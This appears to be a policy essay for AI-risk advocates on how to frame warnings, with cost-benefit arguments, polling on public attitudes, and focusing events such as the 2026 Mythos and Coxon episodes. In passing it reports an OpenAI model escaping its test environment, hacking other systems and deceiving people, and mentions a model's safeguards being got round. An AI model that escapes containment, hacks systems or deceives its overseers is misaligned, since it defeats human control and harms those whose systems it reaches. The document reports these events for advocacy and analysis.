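Whittlestone, who advises on AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, describes three paths for advocates whose government isn't interested. They can try to raise its interest, or prepare for the moment when interest returns. On the second path, they treat the level of interest as fixed and look for proposals that reduce the risk and also "genuinely" serve some other goal of the government. She gives three examples:

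- Technologies that defend against AI risks. AI could speed up vaccine development, which would help against pathogens that somebody had engineered with AI. This should appeal to a government that wants growth and innovation.
- Better official monitoring of AI capabilities, like the British institute's work. It also helps a government to spot useful applications and to understand foreign threats.
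- Crisis preparedness. AI could make cyberattacks on critical infrastructure more frequent and more severe, and any government would have to deal with the result. Preparing for these also builds the capacity to notice early signs of something worse.

She warns against trying to "shoehorn in" safety policies under the pretence that they serve some other purpose. One check is to tell officials the whole reason for a proposal and see whether they still want it. A minister who wants protection against cyberattacks will probably still want it after learning that the proposal's author also worries about extinction. If officials support a proposal only because they don't know the whole reason for it, a journalist or a rival can end it by asking one question about its purpose.

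An honest proposal can still do little about the core risk. Faster vaccine development doesn't help with an AI system that escapes control. A government can monitor a threat without being obliged to act on it. The government's other goals can also change as quickly as its interest in safety. A vaccine proposal might suit an administration that wants innovation, but not the one that cancelled mRNA vaccine projects in 2025. Advocates who take this approach therefore need several proposals tied to different goals.

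### Catastrophes in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Many advocates care about existential risk mainly because extinction would prevent all future generations from existing. Shulman and Thornley think this a poor argument to take to a democratic government. Many people reject its premise, and it implies that the present generation should accept extreme costs for tiny reductions in risk. They argue instead that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations do not matter at all, using the method by which American agencies already judge road safety and pollution rules. Their calculation for the United States goes as follows:

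1. A global catastrophe is an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Ord's estimates for the next 100 years are 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83 percent. That leaves a risk of 17 percent a century, or about 1.85 percent a decade.
2. With fewer than 9 billion people alive, each person's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least 5/9. An American's risk over the decade is therefore about 1 percent, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.
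3. A ten-year programme of prevention would cost about $320 billion, which they round up to $400 billion. Most of it would pay for pandemic preparedness, including a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens. Nuclear risk and AI would each get up to $10 billion.
4. They assume that the programme lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points over the decade. Each American's risk of death then falls by about 0.055 points, which among 330 million people means 181,500 lives saved on average.
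5. The Department of Transportation values a statistical life, meaning one death avoided through small reductions in many people's risk, at between $7 million and $16.5 million. At the lowest value, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
6. Agencies count future benefits for less than present ones. At the highest official rate, 7 percent a year, and with the whole benefit arriving after ten years, $1.27 trillion shrinks to $1.27 trillion / 1.07^10, or $646 billion.

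The benefit is more than one and a half times the cost. About 80 percent of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are alive today, so the programme is worth its cost even to voters who care only about themselves and others alive today. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, which makes the benefit more than five times the cost. With the department's main value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3 percent, the benefit is more than twenty times the cost.

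The result depends mostly on step 4. On the cautious figures, the programme breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.06 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend a reduction of 0.1 points by asking readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours and to accept that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That reduction is about a twentieth of the decade's risk, which seems modest. But a reduction of 0.5 points would be more than a quarter of the risk, a lot to expect from a programme that spends at most $10 billion on AI, the source of over half the risk in step 1. A sceptic who puts the whole risk below 0.06 percent a decade can also reject the conclusion without disputing the method.

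A separate calculation for pandemics is more persuasive to such a sceptic because it doesn't require forecasting an unprecedented event. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so a programme that lowered the annual chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth up to $32 billion a year. Pandemics that bad have come about once a century, which makes the annual chance about 1 percent, so the programme would need to reduce the risk by only a fifth.

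Since Reagan's time, presidential orders have required agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations, so officials of either party know the method. But most of this programme is spending, which Congress decides without any such test, so good benefit-cost ratios alone would probably not have saved the 2021 pandemic plan.

### What the cost-benefit version leaves out

The calculation gives no weight to future generations, so it cannot justify much spending on refuges, which are shelters where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. Refuges would save few people alive today but might save the species. The calculation also excludes preventive measures that cost more than they are worth to the present generation, such as paying researchers to stay away from dangerous technologies. And it shifts money towards reducing the risk of nuclear war, which Ord thinks is far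 more likely to kill billions than to permanently end humanity's prospects (5 percent compared with 0.1 percent this century).

Shulman and Thornley reply that little is lost, because each extra measure helps less than the one before. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10 percent chance of spreading and, if it spreads, a 10 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1 percent. Safer laboratories that halve the first chance would reduce the total risk by half a percentage point, as would a detection system that halves the second. Once one is in place, adding the other would reduce the risk by only a quarter of a point. For refuges, they suggest persuading citizens of the longtermist case and counting what those citizens would pay. If each American paid $5 a year, the annual total would be $1.65 billion.

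This reply works better for pandemics than for AI. Many AI campaigners want to slow or halt development, which would cost the government little but could deprive people of valuable products and medicines. A cost-benefit analysis would count those losses, and Shulman and Thornley list very cautious regulation of technology among the burdens of a strong longtermist policy. If a campaigner uses their argument to get research funding, a treasury may later use it against a pause. The argument also replaces extinction with 5 billion deaths. To keep the core of her message, the campaigner can say that extinction is possible and that the spending would be justified even if it were not.

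### Which framings move people

AI has not yet divided voters by party as climate change has. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 84 percent of Republicans, 85 percent of Democrats and 87 percent of independents saw at least some risk to society from AI. In a survey of 1,330 US adults by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 65 percent, including majorities of all three groups, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) also start from the observation that AI is not strongly polarising in advanced democracies. A message for both parties therefore doesn't have to overcome much partisan hostility, at least for now.

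The message does not have to introduce the idea of extinction. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered US voters in which 27 percent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct. Only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. The problem is that few voters treat AI as a priority, so a framing that makes people agree more strongly may still not lead them to act.

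In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tried to find out what would make people act. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, four at a time, and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Messages about jobs ranked highest, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last overall. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did best among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Messages about jobs may be less useful than their rank suggests, because people in focus groups rarely connected the fear of losing work with political action and thought retraining was their own responsibility. Messages about children varied least in how well they did, so they depend less on exact wording.

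The method can only rank messages, so one has to come last even if all 18 are persuasive. Trippenbach and colleagues did not measure whether a message changed a participant's opinion or led to a petition or a letter. They also work for organisations that campaign on AI or advise on its governance. Still, existential risk ranked last or second to last in most groups, which is a fair reason not to open with extinction.

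Real examples may matter more than the choice of theme. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes tests that the research firm Engagious ran in the summer of 2026, in which participants continuously registered their reactions to a script. The first version cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found it fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second version replaced those warnings with the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Catastrophic risk then seemed plausible to conservatives too. But Engagious had also rewritten other parts of the script between rounds, so the incident may not account for all of the change, and it published neither the number of participants nor the size of the effect.

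Participants in the first round supported the six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives accepted specific measures more readily than "more regulation". Liberals liked the measures too, but some doubted that companies would obey them or that the government would enforce them competently. The script that worked began with jobs, children and privacy, then discussed the incident, and only then raised catastrophic misuse and AI that threatens humans by itself. It varied the reason to care and the example but still described the whole danger.

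Hostility to the industry seems to be another widely shared reason to care. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* found that, of all the statements it tested, US voters agreed most with two that presented AI as an enemy of the working man and a tool of a rich elite. This frame can turn people against AI companies without telling them anything about extinction, so pairing it with the core of the message is at least as important as it is for the other frames.

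*Voters are surprisingly open to talking about AI risk* is an activist's account of canvassing in New York for a congressional candidate. He reports that by 2026 he could tell voters "we could lose control over it" and have a full conversation with about 90 percent of those he spoke to. He had canvassed for about 160 hours and had never seen an issue do so well. These were people in a Democratic primary who had stopped to talk, so the figure is weak evidence about the country as a whole. One reader objected that most people feel they have no control over AI because companies and employers decide how to use it. A voter could therefore agree with the activist's warning about losing control without thinking of an AI takeover.

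### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Critics of existential risk warnings often object that the warnings draw attention and money away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost privacy. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct this objection in two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it attracts hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, helps companies focus public discussion on the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. The second is that if it has these effects, it distracts from present harms.

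Swoboda and colleagues doubt both premises. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in 2023, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, and more investment could fund work on both present and future problems. Many academics and others with no stake in the companies signed the best-known statement on extinction risk alongside executives. One of the writers works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so an experiment by two researchers without that connection is useful.

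*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three studies of 10,800 people, all in the United States except for 1,500 in Britain. Some read five headlines about existential risk, others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read none. The existential risk headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third, but people still worried more about immediate harms.

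It is slightly less clear whether those worries weakened. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result of borderline statistical significance after correction for the many hypotheses. In the third and largest study, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The samples were balanced by ideology, but Hoes and Gilardi don't report the effects by party.

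The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats this as a refutation of the distraction claim, but it refutes only the claim about readers. Five headlines can't test the critics' main argument, which is about legislators' time, research money and speaking invitations, all of which are limited in a way that worry is not.

Leading with present harms may also distract from extinction risk. The New York canvasser feared that voters' anger would produce bans on AI in mental health care, which would do nothing to prevent extinction. At the G7 in 2026, governments prioritized child safety among AI risks, and the ministerial declaration left out loss of control. A campaign that wins support by talking about children may end up with a child safety law, and it should decide beforehand whether that would count as progress.

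### How adaptation goes wrong

A series of reasonable compromises can remove the core of the message. Around ten civil society organisations, whose staff took catastrophic risk from AI seriously, sent a joint submission to an international consultation. It referred to unacceptable risks but named none, not even cyberattacks. The organisations wanted it to gain them access to officials, and feared that officials who disagreed about one risk would stop reading. One invited group argued for two weeks that the text should name the risks, then declined to sign and sent its own submission. The problem extends beyond this case. Of 1,534 submissions to the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI governance, about 7 percent discussed loss of control and fewer than 1 percent explicitly discussed existential risk.

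An organisation can test for this by giving the text to someone who doesn't know the organisation and asking her what could happen, how likely it is and what would help. If she doesn't mention extinction, officials won't either. The same test would catch the canvasser's problem with "control". An organisation that still wants to sign a vague coalition letter can publish its own statement on the same day.

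Audiences also compare what they are told, and opponents help them do it, so anyone who publishes a message test should expect the people it targets to read it. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng describes a British group's study that found extinction messages had largely failed, while job loss and harm to children motivated people. Ng says he respects anyone who sincerely fears extinction, though he disagrees, but he objects to organisations that survey the public to find whatever message will turn it against AI. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, criticises a different survey for making people choose between helping workers and helping technology companies, as if no policy could do both.

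An advocate can check the versions of her message by imagining that each audience will read all of them. She wouldn't need to explain why the examples differ, but she would need to explain why the probabilities differ, or why she made a modest request to one audience after telling another that only a complete halt will do. Shulman and Thornley pass this test unusually well. They make their cost-benefit case in a book about longtermism, say openly that they also care about future generations, and urge fellow longtermists not to lobby privately for more than the analysis supports.

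A borrowed frame can do more harm than a vague one because it may justify the opposite policy. For example, rivalry with China gets the attention of conservatives, who worried more than liberals in the Engagious groups about China obtaining advanced chips. But if the danger is that China will get powerful AI first, the natural response is to build it faster. Some conservative men in those groups feared that American rules would leave China unrestrained, although most of them supported a binding international agreement. Similarly, the atomic scientists' descriptions of nuclear war convinced many Americans that the country needed more bombs.

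People who fear AI don't necessarily want less of it. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, and found that those who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support its military use. This is only a correlation, and it surprised the researchers. Perhaps people who think AI is dangerous want their own military to have it.

An advocate can test a frame by writing the speech an opponent would give if he accepted it completely. If he could say "and that is why we must go faster" without contradicting anything in her version, she has left out a necessary premise. When the frame is competition with China, the missing premise is that an AI system nobody can control would threaten both countries, whichever built it. Once she includes that premise, the fear of falling behind becomes a reason to seek an agreement that inspectors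 can verify. If she has a little money, she can also test the frame with a survey, showing it to half of a random sample and asking everyone whether AI development should speed up or slow down.

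## Tying the message to current events

Even a well-tested message needs an occasion, such as a focusing event, because editors and officials rarely make time for a danger that hasn't changed. The political scientist Thomas Birkland pointed out that officials and the public learn of a focusing event at almost the same time. Officials therefore have no head start in deciding what it means, which gives advocates a chance to influence how the event is understood.

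Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compared how Congress reacted to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The reaction depended heavily on who was organised beforehand. Hurricanes had many victims but hardly any group that pressed for prevention, so Congress talked mostly about relief. Earthquakes had a community of engineers and seismologists with ideas about safer buildings. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 helped environmental groups end a deadlock over spill liability that had lasted more than a decade, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year. After nuclear accidents, opponents of nuclear power cited the accident, while supporters cited the safety systems that had worked. AI probably resembles nuclear power most closely, since both the industry and its critics are organised.

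### Responding to an event

1. Decide in advance which events would count as evidence for the warning, and which would count against it. An AI model that breaks out of a test environment belongs on the list, but a chatbot that gives a rude answer doesn't. Without such a list, an advocate will be tempted to use whatever is in the news, and so will her opponents. In February 2015 Senator James Inhofe brought a snowball onto the Senate floor to cast doubt on global warming.
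2. Check the facts in the original document or with somebody who was there. There is usually time for this, since coverage of a disaster tends to peak several days after it.
3. Say in one sentence how the event bears on the larger threat. After an escape from a test, this could be: "If developers can't contain today's models, they are not ready to contain much stronger ones."
4. Make one request, of somebody who has the power to grant it.
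5. Put the investigation, the trial and the anniversary in the diary, and return to the story then. Reporters will be looking for something to say on those dates, and by then the facts will be clearer.

### *The Day After* and *Oppenheimer*

The American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri, on 20 November 1983. The Nation's *It's Time to Face Up to Our Nuclear Reality* puts the audience at more than 100 million, nearly two-thirds of everyone watching television at the time. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) puts it at over 80 million. Because the date was known in advance, researchers could question people beforehand, which they can almost never do with a real disaster.

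Crossen and colleagues telephoned random national samples on the evening of the broadcast, before and after the film. They also examined how many people contacted the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and antinuclear groups. The film did not transform views on weapons or nuclear war, and no new antinuclear crusade followed. The one surprising change was that people rallied round President Reagan. This may have been partly because ABC followed the film with an interview with his secretary of state, George Shultz, so many viewers heard the administration's interpretation first.

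Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, found much larger effects. They interviewed the same households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. Nuclear war had become more salient, and people rated their chances of surviving one lower. They also had less confidence that their own political actions could help prevent a war, yet more of them intended to act, though telling an interviewer about an intention takes less effort than writing to Congress. This study mostly measured feelings and priorities, while the previous one mostly measured policy views.

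Many of these changes also appeared among people who had not seen the film, which Schofield and Pavelchak attribute to the publicity around it. But Soviet negotiators walked out of arms talks three days after the broadcast, and the second interviews may also reflect reactions to the walkout. The film's effect is harder to detect over a longer period. Powell notes in a University of Chicago master's thesis that Americans' expectation of nuclear war had peaked in 1982 and was already declining when the film appeared.

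Reagan was the film's most important viewer. He saw it at Camp David a month before it aired and wrote that it left him "greatly depressed". Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, argues that the film helped turn him towards arms control. Mental Floss' *When The Day After Terrorized 100 Million Viewers* quotes more of the diary entry, in which Reagan concluded that the country must do all it could "to have a deterrent" and to prevent a nuclear war, a conclusion that an advocate of new missiles could also have accepted.

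*Oppenheimer* (2023) also drew enormous audiences, but Meyer doubts it can play the political role that *The Day After* did. He describes the most visible nuclear films of the Cold War as responses to movements that already existed. In 1983 a viewer who wanted to act could join a local freeze group and ask her senator about a particular resolution. *Oppenheimer* was about the 1940s and 1950s, and its audience in 2023 had no campaign of that size to join. A film can apparently bring people to an existing organisation but doesn't create one. A peace group that learns of a coming release should therefore spend the preceding months building up its local branches and deciding what to ask viewers to do.

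### Hansen's testimony

On 23 June 1988 James Hansen, a NASA climate scientist, told a Senate committee that he was 99 percent confident that the Earth was warming. It was about 37°C in Washington that day, and a severe drought was ruining crops across the Midwest. His testimony made the front page of the *New York Times*. Hansen had told the same committee much the same thing the previous November, with little effect. The science had hardly changed in those seven months, so the weather most likely explains the difference.

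Hansen was careful to say that nobody could blame a particular heatwave or drought on the greenhouse effect, but that the effect made such events more likely, so a cool summer in 1989 would not have refuted him.

The share of Americans who said they had heard or read about the greenhouse effect rose from 39 percent in a 1986 poll to 58 percent in September 1988. In August 1988, George H. W. Bush, then running for president, promised to meet the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". The sociologist Sheldon Ungar (1992) argued that the summer's weather, more than any scientific finding, had made global warming a public problem, and that attention fell as the weather became less dramatic. The institutional results lasted longer. Governments set up the United Nations climate panel that November, though preparations had begun before the heatwave, and in 1990 Congress passed the law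 that requires the National Climate Assessment.

Senator Tim Wirth, who organised the hearing, later told interviewers that his staff had opened the windows the night before to make the air conditioning less effective. He eventually withdrew the story, but people who think climate science is theatre still repeat it. An advocate who embellishes an event gives opponents a story they can use for decades.

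### Asteroids

On 15 February 2013 an asteroid about 20 metres wide, which nobody had detected beforehand, exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia. The blast broke windows across the city and injured more than a thousand people, mostly with flying glass. Both houses of the US Congress held hearings within five weeks.

After a meteor exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in February 2013, NASA's budget for finding dangerous asteroids doubled, from about $20 million in 2012 to about $40 million in 2014. But it had already grown fivefold between 2009 and 2012, so the meteor accelerated an existing increase. At the United Nations, a working group had spent more than a decade planning an asteroid warning network, and its recommendations were ready the same month as the explosion. The General Assembly welcomed them that December.

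The effect on public opinion is less clear. In a Pew survey five years later, 62 percent of Americans thought that monitoring asteroids should be a top priority for NASA, but we can't tell from a single figure whether Chelyabinsk had changed anyone's mind. The event was also a poor match for the existential threat. An asteroid would have to be roughly a kilometre wide or more to end civilisation, and astronomers had already found most of those. An honest advocate in 2013 would have asked for better searches for smaller asteroids, and would have said that these could destroy a city but not civilisation.

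### How long disasters change opinion

News coverage of a disaster usually fades within weeks, and the effect on opinion seems similarly short. Konisky, Hughes and Kaylor (2016) matched American surveys with records of extreme weather and found that people in places with more extreme weather were slightly more concerned about climate change, but only recent weather made a difference.

Changes in behaviour can last longer than worry. Gallagher (2014) found that the number of flood insurance policies in a community rose by about 9 percent after a flood and took roughly nine years to return to its old level. Households that have bought a policy can keep renewing it after their worry fades.

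Party also affects who responds to an event. Hazlett and Mildenberger (2020) found that Californians living within a few kilometres of a recent wildfire voted for environmental measures more often, but only in Democratic areas.

Germany shows what a government can do after a disaster, before public opinion recovers. It decided in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, but extended the life of its reactors in 2010. Within four months of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, parliament voted to close them all by the end of 2022. An energy crisis delayed the last closures until April 2023. Other countries saw the same news from Japan and kept their reactors. Germany already had a decades-old antinuclear movement and an earlier law to return to, which fits Birkland's findings about prior organisation.

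### Claude Mythos Preview

Two events in 2026 can be compared because one mainly influenced officials and the other mainly reached the public. On 20 March the White House published a framework for AI legislation that left companies largely free of regulation. On 7 April the AI company Anthropic described a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, in its *System Card* (2026). The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic gave access only to selected companies, so that they could strengthen their defences.

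GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* (2026) describes the reaction to Mythos. Within three days, the treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in finance leaders to discuss the danger to banks. On 17 April the administration met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and took a much friendlier tone towards him. According to Punto Informatico's *Controllo governativo dei nuovi modelli AI negli USA*, officials then considered mandatory checks on new models before release, and Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department test theirs early.

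Advocates tried to connect the news to the larger threat. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, urged policymakers to consider the risk of losing control of such systems as well as the risk of hackers misusing them. The government's next major step showed little sign of this broader concern. Hendrix (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials believed someone had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic disputed that this justified a recall, but switched off both models for all customers. The government had lifted the controls by 1 July.

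Public opinion changed far less than official behaviour. In late June, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 50 percent a year earlier. To most voters, Mythos Preview was a product they couldn't use, but it gave the Treasury a specific problem within its duties.

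### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so critics could not easily accuse him of promoting the company. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent.

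Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. A similar warning from Jan Leike, on leaving OpenAI in 2024, had 6.1 million views, and one from Mrinank Sharma, on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, had about a million. Lichtenberg thinks public opinion had changed by the time of Coxon's post, because opposition to data centres became a majority view in February and March. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, points to the Hugging Face incident that summer, which gave people a concrete example of an AI system out of control.

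Luck may have mattered as much. Lichtenberg cites research on availability cascades, in which a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a false warning as easily as a true one, so the size of the audience is no evidence that Coxon was right. The 100 million views may also include repeat views, and viewers did not necessarily agree with the warning.

Politicians reacted within about 48 hours. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell", and in Britain a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* describes the Pro-Human Assembly, a forum in Washington that Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, headlined a week after the post. Sanders also proposed a ban on developing superintelligence. Trump rejected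 the idea, and the House was in recess until November.

Many of that month's polls asked a question for the first time, so they cannot show a change in opinion, however dramatic they look. In a survey for Politico on 13–15 September, for example, 63 percent of 2,064 Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) adds that 48 percent wanted to pause development and 31 percent wanted it to continue. The table has questions that pollsters asked both before and after September's news. Its Reuters/Ipsos figures come from The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, and its figures on the end of humanity come from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

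| Question | Earlier | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI has a negative effect on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36% in August 2026 | 39% |
| Technology is the country's most important problem (Gallup) | Below 0.5% in July 2026 | 1% |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity, liberals (YouGov) | 42% in 2023 | 61% |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity, conservatives (YouGov) | 45% in 2023 | 44% |

The three-point rise in the Reuters/Ipsos poll could be chance, given its sample of 1,277. YouGov found a large change among liberals, but it happened over three years, and much of it may have come before Coxon resigned. Amodei and other chief executives also called for slower development that September, so no poll can isolate the effect of one post. In Britain, LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports that almost one in four adults said they had cut down on AI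 or stopped using it. That figure relies on people's memory, and few had stopped altogether.

A month later, AI was still a fairly low priority for voters. According to Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44 percent of registered voters called it very important to their vote, which ranked it eleventh of 16 issues. Supporters of Democratic candidates were 20 percentage points more likely to call it very important than supporters of Republicans. A possible explanation for the low ranking is that Coxon left out the fourth step. Forlini criticises him for naming no project to stop, no law to pass and no specific misconduct. Coxon addressed his main appeal to other researchers, so frightened voters had nothing to ask for. Forlini also acknowledges that Coxon's lack of detail may make it easier for colleagues to speak up without carrying the burden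 of proof.

### The case against relying on shocks

Some advocates put off unpopular proposals because they expect a disaster to make them popular. Leicht gives the most thorough criticism of this plan in *Against Wake-Up Calls*, where he says he thinks a shock may never come in a useful form. Safeguards may prevent the small harms that would alarm people while leaving a determined group able to cause a huge one. Jobs may disappear too gradually to make headlines. In his view, the public hardly notices near misses.

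When a disaster comes, investigators may establish AI's part in it too late to shape the political response. An AI-assisted cyberattack looks much like any other, so politicians will respond with rules on cybersecurity. Leicht compares this to the origins of Covid-19, which people began to debate seriously only years after the deaths.

He also worries that the first shock will concern the wrong problem. A faked video that upsets an election, or a wave of redundancies, would bring in platform regulators and trade unions, not people who work on loss of control. By the time a more relevant disaster happened, parties would already have taken their positions and passed their laws. He compares this to the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built against a real German threat, which the German army went round in 1940.

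The Mythos Preview episode of 2026 was a near miss, since the company held the model back before anyone had used it to cause a catastrophe, but it still changed official behaviour within days. So near misses can matter to officials who understand them, though Leicht seems to be right about voters. Official positions also kept changing after the first shock. In less than four months, the American government went from a hands-off framework to an export order and back to permitting the models.

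His other objections hold up better. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face without either company noticing at first. OpenAI was willing to say what had happened, but a criminal group would not be. The June order dealt with foreign access to two models, which has little to do with whether anyone can control them. Public anger is directed more clearly at data centres. In the Pew survey, 61 percent of voters disliked leaders who support building them in their area, and a politician could satisfy those voters by moving the data centre elsewhere.

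Leicht recommends that advocates prepare for shocks by developing better ways to identify AI's part in a harm quickly, and by forming alliances with unions and other groups that an unexpected event might make prominent. These preparations require few resources compared with what they protect. But it is a mistake to postpone work that could succeed today, because some policies may never have a better chance than they do now.

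### How it goes wrong

The most common failure is claiming more than an event shows, which often happens as people retell a story. *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, an explainer for a general audience, opens by saying that Anthropic has built an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth. Few outsiders had used the model that April, and even the government's main cybersecurity agency had no access to it. People also exaggerated Coxon's claims when repeating them. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he called the companies' safety work inadequate, not fake. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'* reports that Hubinger said the risk from current models was low, but many summaries leave that out. If a retelling has dropped the original speaker's main qualification, the advocate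 should restore it before repeating the claim.

An event can also be a bad choice because the next few years may contradict the warning tied to it. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, some campaigners presented it as an example of what warming would bring every year. No major hurricane struck the American mainland between late 2005 and August 2017, and sceptics pointed this out every season. That gap would not have contradicted a claim about likelihood, such as Hansen's.

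An advocate appears to exploit victims when the policy she asks for would not have helped them. If a teenager has died after long conversations with a chatbot, a campaign that cites his death to argue for limits on computing power will look callous, however sincere the campaigners are. It also looks exploitative if the family learns of the campaign from the news, or if the advocate stops mentioning the case once press coverage ends. It helps if the people who were harmed decide what to say. Nihon Hidankyo, the organisation of Japanese atomic bomb survivors that won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2024, has spoken for its own members since 1956, and hardly anyone accuses it of using them.

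Repeated alarms can lower trust, though the evidence is mixed. Simmons and Sutter (2009) found that American tornadoes killed more people where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. Expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher when the false alarm rate was one standard deviation higher. Ripberger and colleagues (2015) found that people in areas with many false alarms trusted the weather service less, which is a likely reason for the additional deaths. But when Dow and Cutter (1998) studied residents of the Carolinas who faced two hurricanes in the summer of 1996, few gave the earlier, unnecessary evacuation as a reason for staying when the second storm came.

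These studies concern warnings that are proved right or wrong within days. A warning about extinction takes much longer to prove wrong, unless the speaker gives a date. Rode and Fischbeck (2021) collected 79 predictions of climate catastrophe and found that the dates of 48 had passed by the end of 2020. They argue that failed predictions damage trust in climate science, although they didn't measure this effect. In a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". If that hasn't happened by 2030, critics will quote the date as a failed prediction and leave out the word "could".

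AI companies have already sounded alarms that the public may count as false. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* notes that OpenAI temporarily withheld GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI published the whole model that November, and no disaster followed. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026 and was selling newer models to the public by June. On 1 July a security expert dismissed Anthropic's warnings as hype (Crilly, 2026, *Security expert*). A company can reasonably explain that it delayed a release to give defenders time to repair security flaws. But it has to repeat that explanation on the day of release, when it would rather talk about the product.

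Stating the probability seems to help more than issuing fewer warnings. In an experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), participants used advice from a computer program to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads against ice. Slightly reducing false alarms made little difference to how often they followed the advice. When the forecast also gave the chance of freezing, they followed the advice more often and made better decisions.

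Astronomers adopted a similar practice after they announced in March 1998 that an asteroid might hit the Earth in 2028 and withdrew the warning a day later. The next year they introduced a public scale from 0 to 10 that combines the chance of an impact with the damage it would do. In February 2025 the estimated chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would strike in 2032 rose to about 3 percent, then fell almost to zero within days. Astronomers had explained from the start that the estimate would probably rise before it fell, so they had nothing to retract when it did fall.

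## Preparing proposals before a policy window opens

When Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, he alarmed a huge audience but gave it no bill to support. That kind of attention lasts a few weeks, and writing a law from scratch usually takes longer. Its drafters have to decide which companies it covers, choose an agency to enforce it, find funding and anticipate how a court would read it. Legislators in a hurry therefore tend to use a text that their colleagues have already debated and that comes from people they already trust.

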